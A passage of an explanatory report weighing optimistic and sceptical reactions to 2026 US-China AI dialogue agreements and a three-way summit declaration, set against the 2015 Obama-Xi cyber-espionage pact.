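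The Chinese government and some Chinese scholars are also positive. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. Asia Times reported that some other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks only because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter controls to follow. The United States did tighten its chip rules in November, three days before the leaders met.

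Sceptics judge the agreements by what they require the governments to do differently. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from a conservative US think tank, found few major new deals in Beijing and no change in the underlying competition. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists saw only an "uncertain promise" in the new channels. Manoj Harjani thought an alert system was easily achievable but doubted that the two sides would use it well. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the leaders remained far apart in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

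The three-way declaration drew similar criticism. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) called it symbolic because it contained no arms-control commitments and set no date for the nuclear dialogue. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, but wanted action on disarmament. But China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the two larger nuclear powers, so its agreement to a dialogue could be a concession.

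An earlier US-China agreement, on hacking, gives each camp some support. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets, and they set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for cybercrime. Security companies recorded far fewer Chinese break-ins over the following months, although the decline had begun the year before. By late 2018 American officials had accused China of breaking the promise. The 2015 agreement stated what each government must not do more clearly than any of the AI commitments, but it too had no agreed way to prove a violation and no set penalty.
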